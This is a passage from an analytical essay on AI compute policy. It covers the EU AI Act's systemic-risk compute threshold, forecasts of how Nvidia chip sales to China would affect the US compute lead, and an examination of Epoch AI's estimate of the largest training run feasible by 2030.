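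A relative threshold also suits the wording of the AI Act, which targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would select roughly that many. A relative threshold would be a poor choice if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on its rank. A model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one, unless society has adapted to the risk.

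The rule would also have practical problems. Developers planning a model couldn't be sure whether the rule would apply to it. The leading companies could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The regulator would need to know the training compute of the largest model, which may well be secret. If the regulator's estimate were wrong by a factor of 2, the threshold would be too, and the rule would cover about four models too many or too few.

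### Whether the EU will change its threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. Their projection of the number of models above 10^25 ranges from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which is hardly precise enough to plan with. But the case for a higher threshold doesn't depend on that projection, since Epoch had already counted 33 such models. The risk of missing a dangerous model is also limited, because the AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

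In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, about as many as exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. A single tenfold increase in the threshold would therefore delay growth in the number of models above it by only about two years, so Erben and colleagues want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would matter to some European companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch's list, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, both well below 10^26. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above the threshold. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported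 an update, and a way for developers to contest the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and planned to brief member states in September 2025. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems, bans some uses and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. Its published summary doesn't mention the compute threshold. If the Commission leaves the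 threshold at 10^25, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that another 40 models will exceed it in 2027.

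## How chip sales would change China's computing power

In 2025, the Trump administration had to decide whether Nvidia could sell China three of its chips, the H20, the B30A and the H200. The Institute for Progress forecast that with no sales and no smuggling, US companies would acquire 31 times as much new compute as Chinese companies in 2026, and that large-scale sales of the B30A would reduce that to 4 times or less. The administration refused the B30A and allowed the H200. The Chinese government then held up most of the H200s, and only tens of thousands are known to have entered mainland China under licence by November 2026.

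### The three chips

The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so the H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, although its memory makes it better than the H100 at running models. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and cleared it for sale again that August. In September, the Chinese government barred its companies from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia made about 460,000 H20s in 2025, which comes to 69,000 H100e.

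The B30A would have been much more powerful. It was reportedly half of a B300, Nvidia's flagship chip, at about half the price, and nearly twice as fast as an H100. A Chinese company could have matched an American cluster by buying twice as many chips, for roughly 20% more money. President Trump decided against exporting it in November 2025.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it.

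### The B30A scenarios

Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) appeared while the B30A decision was still open. It contains nine scenarios for 2026, measured in B300-equivalents. In all of them, American companies design 6.89 million B300-equivalents of chips, Chinese companies make 167,000, and US buyers get 75% of the American chips that don't go to China. The lead follows from a short formula:

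US lead = 0.75 × (6.89 million − chips diverted from other buyers) / (167,000 + American chips that reach China).

Each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers, unless manufacturers can make extra chips for China.

| Scenario | American chips reaching China (B300-equivalents) | US lead if supply can expand | US lead if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
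| No exports, 4% of US chips smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative: 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline: 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive: 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The formula reproduces every published lead, but it conflicts with one sentence in the institute's text. In that sentence, the institute gives sales to China in the aggressive scenario with expanding supply as 31% of planned output, which would produce a lead of 2.2. The published lead of 1.6 requires sales equal to 45% of planned output. The 31% is China's share of total output after the extra production.

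The conservative figure of 26% was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls of 2022. The baseline of 45% is based on Chinese stockpiling of chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The institute didn't attach probabilities to any of the nine scenarios, so their middle value, 3.3, has no special meaning. The reporter Karen Freifeld called the fourfold lead "a median scenario" in which China gets a small amount of chips, but four isn't the median, and 1.13 million B300-equivalents, or about 2.3 million B30As, isn't a small amount.

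The institute's summary compares a 31-fold lead under a ban with a less than fourfold lead under B30A sales. But the 31-fold figure depends on smuggling stopping completely. If smugglers keep taking 4% of American chips, the rate the institute extrapolates from CNAS's estimate for 2024, the lead under a ban is 11.7-fold. Conservative B30A sales then reduce the lead by a factor of about 3 instead of 8. The larger factor includes the effect of ending smuggling, which a decision on the B30A would not have achieved.

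The leads also describe only the chips made in one year. The institute puts the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold. If that ratio applies to all installed chips, the institute's production figures imply roughly 4.0 million B300-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025 and 0.8 million in China. Adding the chips from 2026 gives the following leads in total compute:

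| Scenario, with supply that can expand | Lead in new compute | Lead in total compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 9.5 |
| Conservative | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Baseline | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Aggressive | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In the worst of the nine scenarios, China gains more new compute than the United States, but the United States still has about 1.7 times as much compute in total. New chips matter more for the largest training runs, but readers who mistake the 31-fold US lead in new compute for the overall lead will overestimate what is at stake in a single year.

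### How many chips China makes itself

Chinese production is one of the most disputed inputs. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Epoch AI's later estimate for the same year is 800,000, and Bernstein's is 700,000. Part of the gap may come from what each counted. Kessler was describing production capacity, but Huawei could sell far more chips than Chinese factories made because it had obtained 2.9 million processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by the end of 2024. The Institute for Progress reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip found TSMC-made processors.

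For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall to 62,000 B300-equivalents, and Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000. The institute averaged the two estimates and added 50% for other Chinese companies, which gives 167,000. Because the forecasts disagree about whether output will rise or fall, their average is a weak basis for a single number, and the institute doesn't publish a range of leads to go with it.

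Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. The Wire China describes an analyst report forecasting more than 700,000 Huawei 910C chips by the end of the year, and contrasts this with the official figure of 200,000. By the institute's conversion, 700,000 of these chips are equivalent to 140,000 B300s, which is below Bloomberg's estimate.

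The table shows the leads recalculated for each of these figures, with the same 50% added for other Chinese companies. The calculations assume that supply can expand, that nobody smuggles chips and that all 700,000 chips in the analyst report date from 2026.

| Estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 | B300-equivalents | Lead with no sales | Lead with conservative sales | Lead with baseline sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
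| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only (1% of Nvidia) | 43,000 | 79 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| SemiAnalysis | 62,000 | 56 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Institute for Progress (average) | 111,000 | 31 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Analyst report in The Wire China | 140,000 | 25 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Bloomberg | 160,000 | 22 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, upper limit (4% of Nvidia) | 174,000 | 20 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The lead without sales varies by a factor of 4, but the lead with conservative sales barely changes. This is because once China has more than a million B300-equivalents of American chips, its own production is a small part of the total. The conclusion that large sales would greatly reduce the lead is therefore much more certain than the figure of 31.

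Changing this would take far higher Chinese output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Ten million would provide about a million B300-equivalents. The lead without sales would then be only 5, and conservative sales would reduce it to 2.4. But each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and the Institute for Progress estimates that China will make enough in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI considers memory the main constraint for now, but expects the shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030.

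The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) likewise argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. According to the summary in TrendForce's *U.S. Council*, the gap between the two companies' AI chips could reach 17-fold by the second half of 2027. Like Epoch AI's analysis, this figure supports the view that Huawei will remain far behind, but it isn't an estimate of how many chips Huawei makes in 2026.

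### The H200 scenarios

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress adapted the scenarios to the H200. It assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get 70% as much compute, because the H200 is less cost-effective for training. It also assumed that Chinese subsidies would not exceed $15 billion and that smugglers would continue to bring in Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

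The results depend heavily on whether companies use 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwells can do 4-bit arithmetic, but H200s and Huawei's chips can't. It is less precise than 8-bit but three times as fast on a B300. With no exports or smuggling, the institute calculates a 21-fold US lead if everyone uses 8-bit arithmetic, and a 49-fold lead if American companies use 4-bit wherever their chips allow it. About 70% of American compute can benefit, so the US total grows by a factor of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4. The institute found no evidence that 4-bit arithmetic was yet making companies' training faster, so 21 was the better estimate at the time.

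With unrestricted H200 sales, the lead falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 in 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 in 4-bit. These figures come from the body of the report, but the summary gives 1.2 as the lowest lead. A sentence in the body also wrongly describes the 8-bit results as assuming widespread 4-bit use.

The published inputs roughly reproduce the lead of 4.0. In 8-bit arithmetic, 70% of the conservative B30A sales equals about 790,000 B300s. China's own chips add the equivalent of 250,000, and smuggled chips add 276,000 if the institute kept its earlier smuggling rate. China's total is then 1.32 million, against 5.17 million for the United States, a lead of 3.9. The 790,000 B300s are equivalent to about 2 million H200s. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly reports the institute's view that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions, and argues that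 the important choice is between selling a few hundred thousand chips and several million.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it, and that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Kessler said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). ITIF argues that the earlier ban on the H20 pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips, as Beijing wanted. It also points out that the H200 belongs to a generation that first appeared in 2022.

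Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's share of China's AI compute before the controls at 90%. That shows how dependent China was on Nvidia, but not how much Chinese chip production new sales would prevent. Forecasting dependence would require estimating how many Huawei chips each Nvidia chip would displace, and when.

The institute's figures allow a rough test. If conservative B30A sales caused Chinese companies to make no AI chips at all in 2026, the American lead would be 4.6 instead of 4.0, still far below the 11.7 under a ban with smuggling. Displacement therefore can't offset the sales in the same year, so the argument has to be about later years.

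To offset 1.13 million B300-equivalents of sales, the United States would have to prevent the same amount of future Chinese production. That is almost seven years of output at the 2026 rate, or about half of what China would make from 2027 to 2029 if its output doubled every year. Supporters of the sales would need evidence that one year of sales could reduce Chinese production by that much.

The Institute for Progress thinks sales would displace very few Huawei chips, because Huawei already sells all it can make and the Chinese government can require companies to buy them. But sales might slow Huawei by giving Chinese developers less reason to improve its software. The institute accepts that a complete ban could in theory push leading developers such as DeepSeek towards Huawei, but says Beijing has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips, which caused a training run to fail. Better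 software would also be of limited use while Huawei can't make enough chips. This argument is stronger for 2026 than for 2030, when memory may no longer be so scarce.

### How many H200s were sold

The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule allowed H200 exports case by case. According to Financial Express, shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which implies a limit of about 1 million for China. The licences suggest a similar total, since Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports an allowance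 of up to 100,000 chips each.

Deliveries were far below this limit. On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). His statement included Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The number of licensed buyers was growing at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), so a count of licences would have been a misleading guide to deliveries.

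In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200s. But most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and Hong Kong didn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters in a story published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The same story cites an earlier report that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

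The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Institute for Progress's notes give a price range of $40,000 to $55,000 per H200. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $24–33 billion. Kessler's testimony makes large deliveries before that quarter unlikely. Nvidia may not have counted chips in storage as sold, or the two sources may be wrong. The revenue is consistent with the reports of about 10,000 chips each for several companies.

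On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't give a reason on the earnings call. In a CNBC interview quoted in Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, she said Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere, so it may be retiring the chip.

The table shows how much each of these quantities would change the lead in new compute. It uses the institute's production figures for 2026, measures compute in 8-bit arithmetic and assumes that supply can expand. The last column again assumes that smugglers take 4% of American chips.

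| H200s reaching China | Lead without smuggling | Lead with smuggling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21 | 9.8 |
| 50,000 (roughly what Nvidia's revenue implies) | 19 | 9.5 |
| 200,000 (upper figure for Beijing's approvals) | 16 | 8.5 |
| 600,000 (reported stock in Hong Kong) | 11 | 6.8 |
| 1 million (approximate US limit) | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 million (conservative scenario) | 5.0 | 3.9 |

If about 50,000 chips entered the mainland, legal H200 sales hardly changed America's lead. The production figures are forecasts, and the American one may be too low. The institute assumed Nvidia's output would grow 1.9-fold in 2026, but Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter was 2.1 times that of a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

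### What the scenarios left out

The Institute for Progress's scenarios assumed that China could buy H200s without a quantity limit, which the rule the government adopted did not allow, so the outcome doesn't show that the scenarios were wrong. But the actual result fell between the scenario with no legal sales and the lowest scenario with legal sales, in which China bought 2 million chips.

In October 2025, the institute wrote that Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips would "likely be short-lived or reduced in scope" if Beijing didn't want to fall further behind. In December, it noted that China had no restrictions on the H200 and no chip to match it, and expected companies to want large quantities. The companies did want them, and by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier,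 according to CNA. The institute was also partly right that Beijing would relax its restrictions, but it misjudged how many chips the government would let through.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a split within China too, between a "buy" camp that wanted the best available chips to speed up Chinese AI and those who preferred to rely on domestic ones. A forecaster could have given each outcome a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance that Beijing would admit the full million chips and a 70% chance that it would admit only 50,000. Expected sales would be 335,000, about a third of the US limit, but the most likely result would be almost no change in the lead. The H20 ban of September 2025 was already a reason to include the possibility that Beijing would admit few chips, though the H20 is a much weaker chip and Beijing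 had less to lose by refusing it.

Chinese companies also found substitutes for the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. Others rented chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the ban could reduce Nvidia's revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the pace of the latest quarter, licensed Hopper sales to China would have earned less than $10 billion a year. A forecast of H200 sales alone therefore leaves out much of the compute that Chinese companies can use.

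### How large a lead is enough

The scenarios are estimates of how much compute would go to China, not of how much better American AI would be with a lead of 10 than with a lead of 4. The Institute for Progress argues that a larger lead would let the United States train better models, support more AI companies and run more AI agents. The Carnegie Endowment adds that an advantage can compound, because better products bring in money for more chips and research. Neither argument includes an estimate of the size of the effect.

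Officials who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how much such a lead is worth compared with export revenue, market share and relations with China. The Council on Foreign Relations describes US policy since 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", and by that standard almost any sale is a loss. ITIF thinks the United States can sell older chips without giving up its main advantage. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) suggest that export rules should aim to keep America's total compute ahead, instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind.

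Such a rule would require officials to say how large a lead they want. If the institute's production figures are right and no chips are smuggled, the United States could sell China about 670,000 H200s in 2026 and keep a tenfold lead in new compute, or about 2 million and keep a fivefold lead. If smugglers took 4% of American chips, the limit for a fivefold lead would fall to about 1.3 million, and a tenfold lead would be impossible even with no legal sales.

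## How large a training run will be possible in 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and roughly what the largest run would use if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch considered four limits: electricity, chips, training data and communication delays between chips. Its published ranges, however, imply only about a one-third to one-half chance that all four would allow a run that large. Chip output and AI power capacity have since grown at least as fast as Epoch assumed, which improves the odds, and money now looks like the main obstacle.

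Epoch simulated each limit separately. The ranges below are 80% intervals, and the text gives a central run size only for chips.

| Limit | Available for one run in 2030 | Central estimate | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 2–45 GW | 8 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 100 million H100e, or 9 × 10^29 FLOP | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | – | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
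| Latency | – | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

### Power

Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW of power. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, that run needed about 27 MW. The larger run would use about 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

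Epoch then estimated how much power one company could use for a single run in the United States:

1. Data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would grow by 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW, leaving about 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most capacity would have 33% of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run. That is 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

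The amount left for AI is the difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch considered growth of 10–30% a year achievable. At 10%, the same calculation leaves 12 GW for AI, including 3 GW for the largest run. At 30%, those figures are 134 GW and 35 GW.

A single site would probably have only 1–5 GW of power, so a larger run would have to use several data centres at once. Epoch found that this should work, since synchronising data centres even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would take only about 0.11 seconds per model update, excluding data transmission time. The bandwidth likely to be available would permit runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

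The trend in chip efficiency comes from measurements since 2010, and several independent estimates support the figure for current capacity. The growth rates come from forecasts by utilities and analysts, while the company's share is largely a judgement. Epoch also assumed that power supply wouldn't grow faster than those forecasts, although it calculated that supplying power to a large run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips.

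### Chips

Epoch expected chip production to be limited by advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins processors to memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC was increasing its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 in December 2024, and planned 60% annual growth through 2026. Forecasts for memory were similar. Epoch therefore assumed that the number of processors produced would grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of new processors by 44% a year. The total computing power produced would then grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually.

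In the median case, one company could use 100 million H100e for training. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 9 × 10^29 operations in about 130 days, which is near the middle of Epoch's assumed range of two to nine months. The growth rates up to 2026 have company plans behind them, but the later ones are extrapolations. The share of chips for one run again depends on judgement. Epoch's argument for devoting 80% of a company's chips to training is that training compute grows fourfold a year while the company uses last year's amount to run existing models. (The text also gives the training share as three-quarters, but a ratio of four to one makes it 80%.)

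### Data and latency

For data, Epoch used a common guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter. With the standard formula for training compute, this gives

training compute = 0.3 × tokens².

The searchable web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch expected images and video to add roughly 400 trillion, based on about 10 trillion images, 10 trillion seconds of video, and 22 tokens per image or second of video. The number of tokens per image or second could be anywhere from 2 to 290, a range Epoch calls "an extremely rough guess".

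Compute depends on the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. The published range is slightly wider because it matches a second pair of token figures in the report, 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion. These figures all exclude synthetic data, which AI models generate.

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish processing one batch of text before it can start on the next. Larger models have more layers, and each layer adds a delay while the chips exchange results. Epoch used known delays for Nvidia hardware, about 110 microseconds per layer within a server, and a batch of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4. On these assumptions, a nine-month run could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP, or about 7 × 10^30 if the chips also have to communicate between servers. The batch size is speculative, but both limits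 are so far above 2 × 10^29 FLOP that this uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion.

### Combining the four limits

A training run needs enough power, chips and data at the same time. If two independent limits each have a 50% chance of permitting a run of a given size, there is only a 25% chance that both permit it. The lowest of the median estimates for each limit therefore overstates how large a run is likely to be feasible.

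Epoch accounts for this within the power estimate. In each simulated future, it takes the smaller of the runs that power and bandwidth would allow across several data centres. It then compares that run with the largest a single site could support and takes the larger. It doesn't describe a similar step for the four limits together. Its headline figure of 2 × 10^29 is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range for power, the tightest limit.

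The table shows the effect, using lognormal distributions fitted to Epoch's published ranges. These are approximations, not Epoch's own results.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Power permits it | Chips permit it | Data permit it | All four, if independent | All four, if perfectly correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^28 | 78% | 96% | 91% | 68% | 78% |
| 1 × 10^29 | 65% | 90% | 87% | 51% | 65% |
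| 2 × 10^29 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 32% | 50% |
| 1 × 10^30 | 19% | 41% | 65% | 5% | 19% |

The truth is probably between the last two columns. Epoch assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in one will probably invest in the other. If the limits are independent, the median estimate for the largest feasible run is about 1 × 10^29 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1 × 10^28 to 6 × 10^29. If they are perfectly correlated, the median is 2 × 10^29.

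The difference between the medians is small compared with the width of the interval. But "likely feasible" should mean a probability above 50%, and the power estimate alone doesn't support that. Epoch could reasonably reply that its assumptions were cautious, especially about new power plants, so the true odds are better than the model's. The word "likely" would then depend on a judgement that isn't in the published ranges.

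### From feasible to expected

Epoch's 2024 report estimated how large a training run companies could carry out by 2030. It estimated that the chips for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, but did not predict whether anyone would spend that much.

*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's September 2025 report for Google DeepMind, distinguishes less clearly between what is feasible and what is likely. Its summary says that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030", but the text that follows argues only that this is feasible. Elsewhere the report predicts that leading models in 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. Epoch gives reasons for expecting companies to pay for this, and it names investment as the largest uncertainty. The prediction therefore depends on continued investment, which readers who see only the factor of 1,000 will miss.

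The report also expects the largest models to use 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which doesn't quite match a thousandfold increase over Grok-3, the largest known model at the time. Based on Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, that increase would give 4.6 × 10^29 FLOP.

In a separate forecast, Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that the largest training run in 2030 will use 4–16 GW of power (10th to 90th percentile). They start with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, then divide by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. Efficiency has been improving by 26–40% a year. Runs had been getting 26–50% longer each year, but they expect this to slow to 10–20% because developers don't want to spend many months training a model with outdated methods. Power would then grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, rising from just over 100 MW to about 4–16 GW in a little under five years.

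If developers can't make runs longer, they may accept slower growth in training compute instead of buying more chips. The lower end of the range therefore follows the historical growth in power.

The EPRI forecast concerns demand and does not model in detail whether companies can obtain the power. The middle of its range, about 8 GW, matches the supply that Epoch estimated in 2024 for the largest run, so demand at that level would use nearly all of that supply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a similar figure of 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer in 2030, but it too extrapolates past growth, so it provides little evidence about supply.

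### Progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that newly added chip capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This rate is in the upper half of the range implied by the 2024 report. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had reported in January 2026 that capacity was doubling every seven months, but that headline refers to capacity in general, not only newly added capacity, so the two figures don't by themselves show that growth slowed.

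If one run can use 26% of the world's chips, the 2024 median of 100 million H100e requires a world total of about 385 million. Companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 385 million in early 2029. If sales grow only 1.5-fold a year, the total will be about 280 million at the end of 2030. Memory could still slow production. By May 2026, it made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

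Power capacity for AI has also grown quickly. Epoch's 2024 calculation implied about 6.5 GW of AI data centres in the United States at the end of 2025. Its later estimate of tens of gigawatts worldwide, with 72% of AI compute in the United States, implies at least 14 GW there. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less.

The estimate of the share of chips that one run can use now looks more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including the chips that run its existing models. A developer would need about a third of the world's AI compute to devote 26% of the world total to one run. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, OpenAI will reach a third in about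 2029.

For training compute to stay on trend, the largest runs must take a growing share of the world's AI compute. According to *AI in 2030*, a leading run in 2025 used about 2.5% of it while it was running. If runs grow fourfold a year, their length stays the same and world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that share will reach 26% in 2030. After that, runs can't keep growing faster than world capacity for much longer.

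Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching 760,000 H100e in May 2026. One planned site would have 3.7 million by January 2028. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 130 days would need about 22 million H100e. If the record kept doubling every seven months from January 2028, one site could hold that many by mid-2029. Under the plans for after July 2026, the record would double closer to every ten months, which would delay this until early 2030, although companies may not have announced all their sites yet.

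None of this shows how large training runs have become, and Epoch has limited data on closed models released after early 2025 (You). Extending the trend from Llama 3.1 405B gives about 10^27 FLOP for the largest run in late 2026. The record site of May 2026 could perform nearly 7 × 10^27 operations in 130 days, so the hardware for a run that size exists. But companies may be using it for other purposes, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

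### Whether growth slows after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this decade's growth can't last because it depends on rapidly rising budgets. The largest training systems became about 160 times faster between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to an estimated $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay calls "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which it considers unrealistic unless AI has become far more capable and profitable.

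Once budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years to repeat.

The essay is less at odds with Epoch's estimate for 2030 than it seems. By its calculation, the $140 billion system of 2028 could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Two more years of cheaper chips at the same budget would raise this to 1 × 10^29, and 8-bit arithmetic would double it to 2 × 10^29, which is Epoch's figure. If companies build the 2028 system, the argument about money mainly concerns the 2030s. One commenter expected 1.56-fold annual growth after the slowdown instead of 1.4-fold, which would raise the 2030 figure by only about a quarter.

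The argument about data matters more for 2030. Sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3 use only some of their parameters for each token. The essay cites research suggesting that they need perhaps 240 tokens of text per parameter to train efficiently, instead of Epoch's 20. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then need 2,800 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss, but further repetition helps less and less.

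Epoch acknowledged in a note that sparse models could lower the data limit at least tenfold, but left this out of its estimate. Dividing the data range by 12 lowers the chance that there is enough data for the run from 82% to 55%. If the four limits are independent, the chance that all of them permit the run then falls from 32% to 22%.

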